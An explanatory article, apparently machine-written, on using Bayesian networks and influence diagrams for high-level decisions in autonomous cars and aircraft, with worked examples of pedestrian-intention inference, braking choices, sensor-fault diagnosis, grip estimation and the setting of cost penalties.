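# Bayesian networks for high-level decisions in autonomous cars and aircraft

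## High-level driving and flying decisions, and what a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities with a probability table for each one. Given observations of a few quantities, a computer can use the graph and tables to update the probabilities of the others' possible states. Engineers use these networks in medicine, speech recognition and computer troubleshooting. Since the mid-2000s, some have also proposed them for autonomous vehicles, particularly for decisions that a driver or pilot usually makes, such as whether to overtake, where to land after an engine failure, and when a machine should hand control to a human.

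### Route, manoeuvre, control

People who study driving commonly divide it into three layers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the "levels" of driving automation, takes this division from a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which roads. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes deciding whether and when to pass another vehicle or change lanes, and how fast to drive. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane. For example, a driver going to an airport makes a strategic decision to take the ring road instead of driving through the city centre, a tactical decision to pass a lorry, and constant operational corrections to the steering with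 little thought.

Aircraft have the same layers on longer time scales. Goerzen, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Hierarchal Planning Demonstrated in Autonomous Flight* (2023), describe a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that flew with three stacked planning programs. The top one looks about 30 minutes ahead and searches a stored terrain map for the lowest-risk path to the destination. The middle one looks up to three minutes ahead and uses a terrain sensor to make a complete new plan every two seconds, keeping the aircraft clear of ridges and towers. The lowest looks about 30 seconds ahead and turns velocity commands into movements of the controls. The engineers point out that a crewed flight has much the same structure. The crew plans the flight on the ground, and the pilot then avoids terrain by eye while passing near the planned waypoints and controls attitude and power by hand from second to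 second.

High-level decisions are choices of manoeuvre, goal or mode of operation. Most of them belong to the tactical layer, but they don't correspond exactly to any one of the three layers. Finding the shortest road to a fixed address is strategic, but it is a map search that needs little judgement. Choosing a field after an engine failure is a choice of where to go, made with the urgency of a manoeuvre. Handing control to a human belongs to no layer, because it settles who will decide. In the Black Hawk, software planned at all three levels, but people still made the high-level decisions. An operator entered the destination, chose when to replan the route, and could call off the mission by switching to a mode in which the helicopter flies in a given direction while avoiding terrain.

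In a self-driving car, these choices come between perception, which turns sensor readings into objects, and control, which moves the wheel and pedals. *The Challenges of Making Decisions in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the system then used by Tier IV, the Japanese company that develops the open-source driving software Autoware. A decision stage picked a planning program to suit the situation, such as a parking program, and that program computed the path. The decision stage was a finite state machine, a list of situations with hand-written conditions for moving from one to another. Engineers could easily understand and explain what it did, but Tier IV acknowledged that it was weak at handling uncertainty and hidden parts of the road.

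High-level decisions are hard because perception makes mistakes, other road users act unpredictably, and a parked truck may hide an oncoming car. The goals also conflict, since a car must reach its destination but would most surely avoid a collision by not driving. In the "freezing robot problem", a scene becomes so complicated that standing still is the only safe choice left. There is also often no agreed right answer to check a decision against. Tier IV notes that two people will agree on which object in a picture is a bicycle, while two good drivers may do quite different things at the same junction.

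Aviation has long treated this kind of judgement as a separate skill. The FAA's *Aeronautical Decision-Making*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's handbook for pilots, attributes roughly 80 percent of accidents to human factors and states that risk decisions belong to the pilot in command, not to passengers or air traffic control. One of its examples concerns a small nick in a propeller blade. A seasoned pilot judges from experience that the nick will not grow into a crack, and flies. A novice who has heard that damaged propellers can fail cancels the flight. They see the same nick but start with different beliefs about it. A Bayesian network includes such prior beliefs, and whoever builds it must write them down as numbers.

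### The graph and its tables

The nodes of a Bayesian network stand for uncertain quantities, such as "the road is wet" or "the oncoming car will give way". An arrow from one node to another means that the first, called a parent, directly influences the second. The arrows can't form a loop, so no quantity can be its own cause, even indirectly. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only a prior, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. Continuous quantities, such as speed, can have a formula instead of a table.

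The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of states. For quantities x1 to xn the rule is

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

or, in short, the product of P(xi | parents of xi) over all the nodes. The vertical bar reads "given".

A full table for ten yes-or-no quantities needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A Bayesian network needs at most 80, eight for each quantity, if no quantity has more than three parents. A person can estimate 80 numbers, or calculate them from records.

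Conditional independence justifies this saving. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them doesn't help predict the other. Suppose a camera and a radar both watch a pedestrian. Their readings tend to agree because the same pedestrian causes both. But if it is already certain that the pedestrian is stepping out, the camera's reading doesn't help predict the radar's. In the graph, both readings are children of one node, and no arrow runs between them. The missing arrow is an assumption that can be false. Heavy fog, for example, may blind both sensors at once. The designer then has to add visibility as a parent of both readings, or the network will treat one shared failure as two separate pieces of evidence.

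Inference means computing posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities of the unobserved quantities given the evidence. It works both along the arrows (observing rain raises the probability of a camera error) and against them (observing a camera error raises the probability of rain).

A Bayesian neural network, which is different from a Bayesian network, is a neural network whose weights have probability distributions instead of single values. Its nodes do not stand for nameable things such as rain or intention.

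### A pedestrian at the kerb

The smallest useful network has two nodes. One is the pedestrian's intention to step out, with a prior of 0.1. The other is the camera's report, and an arrow runs to it from the intention. The quality of the report depends on the weather, so its table has a dry half and a wet half:

| Weather | Pedestrian intends to step out | Probability that the camera reports "stepping out" |
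|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | 0.9 |
| Dry | No | 0.02 |
| Rain | Yes | 0.7 |
| Rain | No | 0.1 |

Now the camera reports "stepping out" on a dry day. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true report by the probability of any report at all:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.09 / 0.108 = 0.83

In rain the same report gives

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.07 / 0.16 = 0.44

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pedestrians intend to step into the road. On a dry day, the camera detects 90 of them and raises 18 false alarms among the other 900, so 90 of its 108 reports are right. In rain, it detects 70 and raises 90 false alarms, so 90 of its 160 reports are wrong.

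Rain lowers the posterior mostly by raising the false-alarm rate. If rain lowered only the detection rate, from 0.9 to 0.7, the posterior would still be 0.80. If it raised only the false-alarm rate, from 0.02 to 0.1, the posterior would drop to 0.5. An engineer adapting the camera for wet weather would therefore work on the false-alarm rate first. The prior matters just as much. On a road where one pedestrian in a hundred steps out, the dry-weather posterior is 0.31.

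When the camera reports nothing, that is also evidence. It lowers the probability that the pedestrian will step out from 0.1 to about 0.01 in dry weather, but only to about 0.04 in rain.

If the weather is unknown, it becomes a third node and a second parent of the camera's report. Suppose it rains a fifth of the time, whatever the pedestrian intends. Inference then averages over rain and no rain, weighted by probability, and the posterior for stepping out is 0.73. The same report also raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.27, since false alarms are more common in the wet. If it then turns out that the pedestrian never meant to move, the probability of rain rises to 0.56. Rain and intention were independent until the report connected them. Two causes of one effect generally behave this way, and people estimating by feel easily get it wrong.

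### Adding time and adding choices

A car observes a pedestrian many times a second, and the pedestrian's intention can change between observations. A dynamic Bayesian network handles this by repeating the same small network at every time step, with arrows from one step to the next. In the example, one arrow would run from the intention now to the intention a moment later. Suppose that somebody who means to step out still means to at the next step with probability 0.9, and that somebody who does not will start to with probability 0.05. After one dry-weather report, the belief that the pedestrian means to step out is 0.83. Carrying it forward a step, before any new camera data, lowers it to 0.76. A second report then raises it to 0.99, while no report lowers it to 0.24. Without the earlier report, the belief after no report would have been about 0.01, so the earlier report still affects the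 result. The 0.99 may be too high, though, because it assumes that the camera's errors in successive frames are unrelated, and a camera that mistakes a signpost for a person will probably do so again a tenth of a second later.

None of this chooses anything yet. An influence diagram, also called a decision network, is a Bayesian network with two further kinds of node. A decision node lists the available actions. A utility node attaches a number to each outcome according to how good or bad it is. The recommended action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

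EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | evidence, action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a car is deciding whether to overtake a slow lorry on a two-lane road. Passing safely has a utility of 1, staying behind 0, and a head-on collision −1,000. If the gap in the oncoming traffic is long enough with probability 0.95, the expected utility of pulling out is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49, so the car should stay behind the lorry. Pulling out is better only when the probability exceeds 0.999. That threshold depends only on the utilities, which a designer has to choose, and not on the sensor data. If the designer set the collision at −100, the car would pull out at a probability of 0.991.

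Pilots learn a coarse form of the same calculation. The FAA handbook has them rate a hazard as probable, occasional, remote or improbable, rate its consequence from negligible to catastrophic, and look up the combination in a grid. In its example, a pilot with no instrument rating plans a 50-mile flight in marginal weather. The chance of meeting cloud is rated "occasional" and the consequence "catastrophic". The grid classes this combination as high risk, so the pilot should stay on the ground or reduce the danger. An influence diagram uses numbers instead of these categories and can update them during the flight.

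Adding a braking decision to the pedestrian network would also make it an influence diagram. When a vehicle must choose a sequence of actions and will learn more between them, the usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which takes much more computation.

### Why people proposed the networks

*Bayesian Networks*, a handbook entry by Judea Pearl and Stuart Russell, traces models built on graphs of this kind to the geneticist Sewall Wright. It traces their development within artificial intelligence to the late 1970s and the problem of combining a person's expectations with evidence from the senses. The name dates from Pearl's 1985 conference paper, *Bayesian Networks: A Model of Self-Activated Memory for Evidential Reasoning*. Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to model how people form a coherent picture from many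 kinds of data when most of their knowledge is subjective, uncertain and incomplete.

Pearl started from how people judge probabilities. They can quickly and fairly reliably estimate how likely a given disease is to lead to a given complication, but they are slow and hesitant to estimate the probability that a long list of things are all true together. Even people who are reluctant to give any number can easily say whether one thing bears on another once a third is known. Pearl concluded that human knowledge consists of small local relations rather than one giant table. A Bayesian network copies this arrangement, starting with the arrows, which people find easy, and then adding a modest set of numbers.

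Two other features of Pearl's 1985 paper matter for vehicles. The first is that probability lets inference run both from hypothesis to evidence, which Pearl called predictive, and from evidence to hypothesis, which he called diagnostic. The second is that each node can keep a separate record of the support it receives from each neighbour. If the graph has only one path between any two nodes, new information then spreads through the whole network in a single pass. The separate records also let a user trace a conclusion back to its sources, and Pearl suggested that people explain their own beliefs by a similar mechanism.

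*Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) sets out the case for using Bayesian networks in cars, aircraft, spacecraft and ships. It starts with the kinds of uncertainty that any such vehicle faces. Sensors are noisy, the vehicle may not perform as it should, people and other agents around it behave in ways that nobody can fully predict, and the surroundings are outside anyone's control. The vehicle's own representation of its environment may also be uncertain.

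Some of their reasons for choosing Bayesian networks have already appeared in the pedestrian example. A network can combine sources as different as a radar return, a database entry and an expert's opinion, and it still gives an answer when something is missing. In one of the works they review, three drones divide a search area according to what each can do. The ordinary methods of division fail if a single figure is missing, an angle that determines a camera's field of view, but the network can use its prior for that figure instead. The answer is then only as good as the prior, but continuing the search with a rough division of the area is usually better than stopping.

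Bayesian networks can also combine expert knowledge with data. A specialist can draw the graph and fill in the tables, or an algorithm can learn either or both from records. Counts can replace the specialist's first estimates as records accumulate. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues found that most of the networks they reviewed came from experts. This suits rare events, which have few records, but such a network can repeat its experts' mistakes.

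Diagnostic inference can trace the causes of problems in the vehicle itself. Another reviewed work describes an aircraft whose file system is nearly full. Writing to it takes too long, so control messages arrive late and the whole aircraft begins to oscillate, much as it would if the pilot were over-correcting. No program raises an error. A network that covers both the software and the flight behaviour can compute whether the full file system or the pilot is the more likely cause.

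The last reason is that engineers can justify the network's decisions. Every node has a name and every table can be inspected, so they can trace a decision back through the graph and see which evidence affected it and by how much. The survey contrasts this with deep learning, already the more popular method for autonomous vehicles, and quotes roboticists who ask how far anyone can trust a deep network when a misclassification may be catastrophic. The survey doesn't mention that the trace only explains how the network reached its answer, which may still be wrong if the graph lacks an arrow it needs.

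### The survey's decision framework

The Madrid researchers used the works they reviewed to put together a general five-module scheme of what a vehicle has to do to make a decision.

1. Trigger point: the vehicle recognises that it must choose, and sets its goals, priorities and criteria.
2. Preparation: it collects information, establishes how much it may decide alone, and checks whether its own functions and its partners are reliable.
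3. Evaluation: it compares the possible plans and predicts their consequences, including who would bear responsibility for a bad outcome.
4. Execution: it acts on the chosen plan.
5. Results evaluation: it checks whether the action solved the problem, and starts again if it did not.

The scheme resembles the FAA's cycle of identifying hazards, assessing risks, choosing controls and monitoring results, and the survey proposes a decision handbook for each type of autonomous vehicle, like the one pilots have. The scheme is more a research programme than a description of existing systems. The researchers could cite no work on the trigger point or results evaluation, and they note that the modules have only been studied separately. They hope for a single network covering all five modules, but warn that it could become extremely large and slow.

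They also acknowledge that everything they reviewed had been tested only in simulation, and they call for trials in real situations. Their own summaries show that this is slightly overstated. One group ran its network on a small ground robot to distinguish cyber attacks from physical interference with the sensors. Another trained a network on data from people supervising drones, to predict how much autonomy the system should have. But neither network controlled a manoeuvre on a road or in the air.

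Only two of the survey's thirteen applications are mainly for choosing an action, and both choose a landing site, one for a spacecraft and the other for an unmanned aircraft with a failed engine. The three for road vehicles assess the risk of malfunction, detect attacks and divide the blame after an accident, but none decides whether to overtake.

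## How one network represents sensors, vehicle, people and surroundings

A network that recommends when to brake has to cover uncertainty in the sensors, the vehicle, other people and the surroundings, the four kinds listed by Díaz de León Torres and colleagues. Engineers model each kind with a small pattern of nodes and arrows. The patterns share variables such as rain, which affects the camera, the tyres and the pedestrians, so they join into one graph. Adding a decision and a score for how bad each outcome is turns the graph into an influence diagram.

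### Sensor readings

The true state is the parent and the sensor reading is its child, as with the pedestrian's intention and the camera's report. Reversing the arrow would still allow correct calculations, but the probability table would be less useful. An engineer can measure a camera's error rates on a few thousand known scenes, and those rates stay roughly the same from street to street, whereas the probability that a report is right also varies with how many people on each street step out.

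Sensors also break, and a table of ordinary errors describes a broken sensor poorly. Nicholson and Brady (2013), in *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks*, first presented in 1992, tracked objects moving around a laboratory divided by light beams. Their basic network allowed no errors, so it treated contradictory signals as impossible. One fix they tried was to replace the certainties in the table with probabilities such as 0.99. The other was to give each reading a second parent, a node for the sensor's health with the states "working" and "defective". Either fix lets the network handle a wrong signal, but only the health node lets it attribute the error to a defective sensor.

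Many cameras feed a neural network that outputs a number, such as 0.8 for "stepping out", instead of a plain yes or no. There are two standard ways to enter that number in a Bayesian network, and they can give very different answers. Pearl proposed one of them, virtual evidence, in 1988. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025), which applies it to medical records, explains the procedure. The modeller adds a child node to the uncertain quantity, marks the child as observed, and builds its table from the 0.8. The detector's output then counts as evidence of strength 0.8 to 0.2, and the prior still matters. With the prior of 0.1 from the pedestrian example, the posterior is

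0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

The alternative is Jeffrey's rule, published in 1965, whose standard example is an object seen by candlelight. It replaces the old belief with the 0.8 and updates the rest of the network to match. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points out that virtual evidence needs the probability of the observation given the state, while Jeffrey's rule needs the probability of the state given the observation.

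The right method depends on how the detector was trained. If half the pedestrians in the training pictures stepped out, its 0.8 has a prior of 0.5 built in, and virtual evidence correctly replaces that with the street's own prior. If only one in ten did, as on the street, the 0.8 already includes the street's prior, and virtual evidence would count it twice. Both methods also need the 0.8 to be calibrated, meaning that eight in ten pedestrians with that score step out, which is hard to guarantee. McCampbell (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that Bayesian neural networks gave more reliable confidence values than the softmax scores of ordinary classifiers.

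Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected a neural classifier of road signs to a Bayesian network for two cars driving in convoy. They converted the classifier's uncertainty into a probability that it had read the speed limit correctly, and made up the other inputs. With distances and speed within limits, the recommendation was "continue driving" at a probability of 70 percent and a simpler form of cruise control at 40 percent. The rule picks the most probable state regardless of how serious an error would be, even though a 30 percent chance of having misread a speed sign may be tolerable and the same chance of having missed a pedestrian is not.

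### Vehicle performance

Grip is the vehicle quantity that matters most for braking. Engineers express it as a friction coefficient, roughly the hardest possible braking as a fraction of gravity. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow in its driving simulations. The braking distance from speed v is v² / (2 × friction × g), so from 50 km/h those values give about 12, 25 and 49 metres. Steering uses the same grip, so on a wet bend where the car needs 0.3 g to stay in its lane, about 0.26 g remains for braking instead of 0.4 g.

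Limits that are safe on ice make a car too slow to be useful on dry asphalt, so the car needs an estimate of grip as conditions change. In one simulated test, a car ahead braked hard on snow. A controller that always assumed dry grip succeeded in half its runs, while the adaptive controller that Yang and colleagues designed succeeded in all of them. Instead of a Bayesian network, their controller uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to label the road dry, wet or snowy, and then looks up one friction value for that label. A Bayesian network would keep a probability for each kind of surface, so the car could treat a road with a 30 percent chance of ice as more slippery than a dry road but less slippery than one that is certainly icy.

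Commercial cars don't measure grip directly, because the sensors would cost too much. *Friction and Road Condition Estimation by Combining Cause- and Effect-Based Methods* (Volkmann, Kortmann et al., 2024) describes a network built to infer it on a test vehicle. Some estimators use the causes of poor grip, such as a wet surface seen by a camera. They work even while the car is coasting, but bad light or a dirty windscreen can cause errors. Others use the effects, comparing the car's motion with a model of its tyres, but they need the tyres to slip a little, which rarely happens in normal driving. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates* (Svensson and Törngren, 2021) showed that neither kind alone was good enough for a car that plans its manoeuvres around the available grip.

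In the network, pavement type and surface condition are the parents of grip, and rain and pavement temperature are the parents of surface condition. Each sensor is a child of what it measures. The camera is a child of pavement type and surface condition, two acoustic sensors that detect spray behind the front wheels are children of surface condition, and the tyre-based estimator is a child of grip. The sensors make up for one another's limitations. For example, the acoustic sensors can't tell water from snow, but the camera can, and the temperature helps show whether the water has frozen.

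Volkmann and colleagues treated the thermometer as practically exact and, contrary to the usual pattern, made its reading a parent of pavement temperature. This saves a node, but the network cannot represent a faulty thermometer.

In a network for an electric drone, battery nodes take the place of tyre nodes. Saha, Koshimoto and colleagues (2011) report that the usable charge depends on the starting charge, the battery's health and the load during the flight. These three factors are natural parents for a node such as "enough charge to reach the landing site". Faults need more care, because the order of events can matter as much as the events themselves. To diagnose drone powertrains, Kulkarni and Schumann use a separate program to check the timing conditions and pass the results to the Bayesian network as evidence, which takes less computation than repeating the whole network at every time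 step.

When there are no records to count, experts have to fill in the probability tables. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a network of a driving system's own capabilities. Experts write an if-then rule for each combination of the parents' states, giving the child's resulting condition, and a fuzzy-logic procedure turns the rules into probabilities. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of parents, and a node with four parents of three states each needs 81.

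### What other people intend

Nobody can observe an intention, so the network represents it as a hidden node. Its children are things a camera or radar can detect, such as a pedestrian's speed towards the kerb or a car drifting towards the lane marking. Its parents are circumstances that affect how likely people are to act, including traffic rules and signals. The same structure can represent an opponent's intention. In a simulated combat drone that Díaz de León Torres and colleagues review, the hidden node represents whether the other side will attack, defend or retreat, and these options are equally probable until reports come in.

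A traffic signal strongly affects the probability that a pedestrian will step out. Suppose that on a dry day this probability is 0.02 when the pedestrian faces a red signal and 0.5 when the signal is green. After the same camera report, the posterior is 0.48 at red and 0.98 at green. *Traffic-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) states that many existing predictors neglect this kind of context, and adds the state of the traffic lights to a neural network. A Bayesian network can include the signal with one more node and one more arrow.

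The network's probabilities are hard to set. *Predicting subjective rage and facial expressions in human driving* (2026) notes that there is still no widely validated model of how people drive, three decades after researchers began applying Bayesian networks to the problem. In 2013 an automated Mercedes drove the roughly 100 km Bertha Benz route through German towns and villages. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) reports that the car's engineers judged it far inferior to an attentive human and named better prediction of other road users' behavior as one remedy.

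Engineers also can't record intentions, so they define them by what people did next and fill in the table from that. For instance, they may record whether a pedestrian entered the road within two seconds. Someone who meant to cross but changed their mind is then counted as having had no intention to cross. The car's approach may have caused that change, in which case the table partly describes the car's effect on pedestrians.

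### Weather and road as common causes

Rain weakens both the camera and the tyres' grip, as Yang and colleagues stress, so in a network weather is a parent of both the camera's report and the grip. If the camera reports a pedestrian stepping out and the weather is unknown, the alarm makes rain more probable, as in the earlier example, and therefore makes a slippery road more probable too. Suppose that it rains a fifth of the time, and that grip is poor with probability 0.05 in the dry and 0.4 in rain. The probability of poor grip is then 0.12 without other evidence and 0.14 after the alarm. A system that estimated grip and pedestrians separately would not include this increase.

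Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, filled in a similar graph from real recordings. Two specialists drew the arrows. Weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the lidar (a laser scanner) misses an object. The graph also includes whether an object is partly hidden. The probability tables came from about 20,000 records from a car with four lidars, driven mostly on motorways near Stuttgart, with separate tables for each 20-by-10-metre patch around the car. The network predicted misses with about 75 percent accuracy, which is hard to judge without the overall rate of misses. If the lidar missed a quarter of all objects, a program that always predicted a detection would be just as accurate.

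Weather depends on the season and time of day. Snow comes mostly in winter, when the sun is low, and fog mostly in the morning and evening. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) models the surroundings of driverless trains and adds season, time of day and temperature as shared parents. He also argues that nobody can maintain conditional probability tables by hand for a model of this size. In his method, the modeller states how often each condition occurs and describes the dependencies with simple functions, and an algorithm works out the tables.

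### Adding the decision to brake

The pedestrian example now has enough nodes for a decision. The camera's report has two parents, the weather and the pedestrian's intention. Weather is also a parent of grip. Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on the intention, the grip and the car's action, which can be to continue, slow down or make an emergency stop. If the pedestrian isn't crossing, there is no hit. The penalty is 1,000 for a hit, 14 for an emergency stop and 1 for slowing down. The other numbers are as follows.

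| | Continue | Slow down | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hitting a crossing pedestrian, good grip | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Probability of hitting a crossing pedestrian, poor grip | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Expected cost after the camera's report, dry | 433 | **13.1** | 16.8 |
| Expected cost after the camera's report, rain | 289 | 21.1 | **19.8** |

Each expected cost is the cost of the action plus 1,000 times the probability of a hit. For slowing in rain, where the probability that the pedestrian is stepping out is 0.4375 before rounding, this is

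1 + 1,000 × 0.4375 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 21.1

The car should slow down in the dry and make an emergency stop in rain, although the probability that the pedestrian is stepping out is 0.83 in the dry and only 0.44 in rain. An emergency stop carries a penalty 13 higher than slowing, so it has to reduce the expected penalty from a hit by more than 13. On a dry road, if the pedestrian is stepping out, the chance of a hit is 1.45 percent with slowing and 0.34 percent with a stop, which reduces the expected penalty by 11.1. An emergency stop therefore isn't worthwhile even if the pedestrian is certain to be stepping out. In rain the chances are 4.6 and 1.32 percent, and the reduction is 32.8. The stop is then better whenever the probability of stepping out is above 13 / 32.8, or 0.40, and the probability in rain is 0.44.

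A small change in the probability of poor grip in rain, from 0.4 to below 0.35, would make slowing the better choice. How a neural detector's output is entered into the network can matter as much. An output of 0.8 becomes 0.31 as virtual evidence, below the threshold of 0.40, but stays at 0.8 under Jeffrey's rule, far above it.

The diagram also shows how much a better grip estimate would help. If the car could measure grip perfectly in rain, it would slow on good grip and stop on poor grip, and its expected loss would fall from 19.8 to 14.1. In the dry, the expected loss would fall by only 2.3, because grip is rarely poor.

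### Who sets the costs

The designer chooses the penalties of 1,000, 1 and 14, like the utilities in the overtaking example. Only their ratios matter, so multiplying all three by ten changes no recommendation. With the other two fixed, the car slows on both dry and wet roads if the penalty for a hit is below about 906, and makes an emergency stop on both if it is above about 1,405. Between those figures, the recommendation depends on whether the road is dry or wet.

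A cost of 1,000 means that preventing one hit is worth slowing down a thousand times, which many people would find far too few. At a cost of 1,000,000, the car would make an emergency stop in dry weather beside every pedestrian at such a kerb, even when the camera detects nothing, because a 1 percent chance that someone is stepping out would be enough. This is the freezing robot problem again. It arises partly because the assumed share of people who step out at this kerb, one in ten, is high for an ordinary pavement. A designer should correct that figure before changing the costs.

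The 14 for an emergency stop is also questionable because it has to cover the danger to people behind, and a following car needs more room in rain too. If the figure were above about 15.4 in wet weather, the recommendation would go back to slowing. *How to Brake?* (2025) accounts for the danger from behind directly, for a row of three vehicles. Its software chooses the middle vehicle's braking based on the total expected harm to all three, and uses a neural network's choice only if its predicted harm is lower than that of a formula-based method. A designer could account for that danger here by replacing the 14 with a node for a collision from behind, with grip as one of its parents.

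However, customers and the law limit the designer's choices, and some of these limits can't be expressed in a single sum. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss a person on the railway track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, but dark-skinned people bear nearly all the risk. He cites the German constitution's ban on disadvantaging people by race and concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately, which minimising the average expected cost doesn't guarantee.

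### Missing readings and faulty sensors

When a reading is missing, inference adds up the probabilities of every value it could have had. For a single camera report, those probabilities add up to 1 whatever the pedestrian intends, so the report drops out and the belief stays at the prior of 0.1. The expected cost of slowing is then 2.5 in the dry and 5.6 in rain, still well below that of the other two actions. A report that nobody is stepping out would instead lower the belief to about 0.01 on a dry day. Software that records a lost camera frame as "no pedestrian" therefore underestimates the probability that someone is stepping out by a factor of about nine.

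In the grip network of Volkmann and colleagues, the tyre-based estimator provides no evidence when the tyres aren't slipping enough for it to work, and the camera, acoustic sensors and thermometer then determine the result.

A missing sensor reading is sometimes informative. Suppose the camera loses 1 percent of its frames in dry weather and 10 percent in rain, and it rains a fifth of the time. A lost frame then raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.71, and that of poor grip from 0.12 to 0.30. The designer has to include "no reading" among the states of the camera node, because otherwise a lost frame leaves both probabilities unchanged.

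Inference from effects back to causes can also identify a broken sensor. Suppose the camera has a 1 percent chance of being defective, and that a defective camera reports "stepping out" half the time, whatever the pedestrian does. On a dry day it reports "stepping out" and the pedestrian turns out to be standing still. A working camera makes this error only 2 percent of the time, so the probability of a defect rises to 20 percent. After a second false alarm about another pedestrian it is 86 percent, assuming that the defect persists and that a working camera's errors are unrelated. A third alarm would then raise the probability that somebody is stepping out only from 0.10 to 0.12, so the camera now has little influence on the network's conclusions. In rain, a single false alarm raises the probability of a defect to only 5 percent, because the rain could also have caused the error.

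Nicholson and Brady showed the same effect with their light beams. Three beams divided a space into four regions in a row, and the network had no information about where the one moving object had started. When the first beam signalled a crossing, the probability that the object had started in the first region rose to 0.88. A signal from the third beam, at the other end, then made the first and fourth regions equally probable. After two more signals from the third beam, the fourth region had a probability of 0.95, and the first beam's signal was almost certainly false.

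They also linked each sensor's health from one time step to the next, so that finding a fault affects how the network treats earlier and later readings. In one test they gave each beam a 1 percent chance of being defective at the start and a 1 percent chance of failing in each step. When a signal proved that a beam was broken, the probability that it had been broken from the start was 0.50, because an initial defect and a later failure were about equally likely beforehand and the signal fit both equally well. An intermittent fault needs a different table, in which a defective sensor still gives some correct readings.

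If a network checks each sensor by predicting its reading from related sensors, one faulty sensor can make working ones appear faulty too. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* separates these apparent faults from real ones by their pattern, since a real fault makes the sensor itself and a specific set of related sensors appear faulty. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) uses a second network, in which real faults are the parents of apparent ones, to calculate the probability that each sensor is faulty.

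Adee and colleagues also used the lidar network to reason backwards, setting "missed object" to true and computing the probabilities of the conditions that might have led to it. Heavy occlusion, where something hides most of the object, had more effect than daylight, particularly far from the car. These probabilities need to be compared with the priors, because daylight accompanies most misses in a set of mainly daytime recordings even if it causes none of them.

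All of these diagnoses require someone to have described the fault beforehand. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which uses a network of rain gauges as its example, calls this need for fault models the main disadvantage of probabilistic diagnosis. A camera knocked slightly out of line may produce errors that fit neither "working" nor "defective" as the designer defined them, but the network will still divide all the probability between those two states. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) propose a partial remedy in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. They use a statistical test to pick out scenes where the network may lack a relevant condition, ask experts what might be responsible, add the answer as a new node and test again.

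## What the mathematics guarantees and where it breaks down

In the braking example, the advice to slow down on a dry road and make an emergency stop in rain was calculated from the graph, the tables and the penalties. Probability theory guarantees that if the graph and the tables are correct, exact inference gives the correct posterior, which is a ratio of two sums of probabilities computed from the tables. If the utilities are also correct, the action with the highest expected utility is the best single choice on that evidence, and no other rule can do better on average.

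The second guarantee holds for averages and ensures little about any single case. Slowing down was the best choice on the dry road, but it still left a 1.2 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian.

Even experts often make judgments that are inconsistent with their own beliefs. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013), a paper from the late 1980s that went online much later, describes a network of about 30 nodes for diagnosing root disease in apple trees. A plant pathologist with ten years of experience supplied the structure and the numbers. For some typical orchards, the pathologist estimated the value of a fungicide to be much higher than the network calculated. After going through the reasoning in detail, the pathologist agreed with the network. The network was more consistent than the expert, but both relied on the same beliefs about apple trees, which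 could have been wrong.

### Tables that grow too fast

A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 1,024 rows, or 59,049 if each parent has three states. The rows also get harder to fill in. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) point out in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* that experts must consider several conditions at once for each row, and that tired experts give more biased answers.

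The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR model. Suppose ten conditions, such as low sun, spray and a dirty lens, can each make a camera miss a pedestrian. An expert gives the probability pi that each condition would cause a miss by itself, and a base rate p0 for misses from all other causes. These eleven numbers fill all 1,024 rows:

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − p0) × product of (1 − pi) over the conditions that are present

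If the base rate of misses is 0.05, and low sun and a dirty lens cause misses with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of a miss when both are present is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.47. But experts asked how often the camera misses people in low sun tend to include the misses that would have happened anyway. Henrion's corrected formula divides the base rate out of each answer, which gives 0.41.

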